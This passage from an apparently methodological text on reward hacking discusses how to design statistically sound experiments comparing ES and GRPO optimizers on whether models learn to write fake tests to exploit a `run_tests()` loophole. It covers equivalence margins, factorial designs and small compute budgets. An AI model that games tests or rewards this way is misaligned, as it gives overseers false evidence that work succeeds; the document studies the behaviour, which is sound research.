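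Without the loophole, neither optimizer's models settled into writing fake tests (0 out of 30 in each case), so the reward caused the habit. A count of 0 out of 30 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

If ES had exploited the loophole in none of its 30 runs and had failed both positive controls, the *p*-value would have been even smaller, but the researchers would have learned only that ES does not work in this set-up.

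### When no difference appears

Now suppose that ES exploits the loophole in 12 of its 30 runs instead of 6. The *p*-value rises to 0.20, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5 to 45 points. The data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one, so they don't show that the optimizers share the exploit. Small experiments easily produce results like this, and a careless researcher could wrongly conclude that exploits are due to the environment by using too few runs.

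Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test presumes that an important gap exists unless the data rule it out. The researchers first state a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then test whether they can reject gaps larger than the margin in both directions. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

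The equivalence margin should depend on the decision that the comparison will inform. Engineers who want to use ES to screen environments before training with GRPO might tolerate a gap of 20 percentage points. Even if both optimizers exploited the loophole in 10 of 23 runs, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from −24 to 24 points, too wide to establish equivalence within that margin. If both true rates are 40%, an experiment would need about 103 runs per optimizer for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 20 points, and about 410 per optimizer for a margin of 10 points.

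Claims that two optimizers share an exploit usually need more evidence than claims that they differ. Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the exploit, starting model and budget tested.

### Crossing the optimizer with the interface

The experiment so far always names `run_tests()` in the prompt. GRPO may exploit the loophole more often only because the prompt gives it something to work with. A factorial design tests this by running both optimizers with both versions of the prompt, one that names the function and one that does not. These invented exploit rates show three possible results:

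| What is going on | GRPO, named | ES, named | GRPO, not named | ES, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the optimizer matters | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Only the prompt matters | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The two interact | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A team that used only the first prompt would see 60% against 20% in both the first and last rows. It would conclude that GRPO is more prone to the exploit, which is true in general in the first row and true only with that prompt in the last. To tell them apart, researchers subtract one gap from the other:

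$$(60 - 20) - (20 - 20) = 40 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives zero for the first row. The walking-robot studies found this kind of interaction when ES and PPO were trained with and without the upright bonus.

An interaction takes more runs to detect than a difference between two rates because the uncertainty in all four rates adds up. Detecting this 40-point interaction with 80% power takes about 36 runs in each cell, or 144 in total, while detecting the simple difference between 60% and 20% takes 46 in total.

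The researchers also have to decide beforehand whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or in relative terms. If removing the function's name cut GRPO's rate from 80% to 40% and ES's from 40% to 20%, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 20, which is an interaction in percentage points. But both rates would halve, so there would be no interaction in relative terms.

### What a small budget can establish

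The basic experiment needs 48 training runs for tuning, 120 for the main comparison and 40 for the positive controls. At 13 GPU-hours each, that is about 2,700 GPU-hours, less than a third of what Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs. With their larger 4-billion-parameter model, which took 49 GPU-hours per run, the total would be about 10,000 GPU-hours. Almost no one has enough compute to run the full design on the largest models.

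Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research rather than run a one-rat version of a study that needs many.

One option is to run the full design on a small model. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in the larger one. Across eight training recipes, the predicted median time was off by 11% on average. One recipe had zero error, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached the threshold before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error is about 13%. So small models can be informative about somewhat larger ones, but both models came from the same family and were trained with GRPO, so it is unknown whether a gap between ES and GRPO would carry over to a larger model.

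Some questions about large models can be answered with little or no training. One recorded exploit is enough to prove that the loophole is reachable. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, about 5% of the answers in one of their training runs, to estimate how often their models produced each exploit. Testing whether an optimizer keeps an exploit can take even fewer answers, since the GRPO runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used only 320 each.

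Even five runs per optimizer can reveal an extreme difference. If four of five runs exploit the loophole with one optimizer and none do with the other, Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.048. A smaller difference, such as four against one, is inconclusive, and zero exploits in five runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%. A team that can afford only ten runs should decide before starting whether a difference that large is plausible. If it isn't, the money is better spent on the positive controls.
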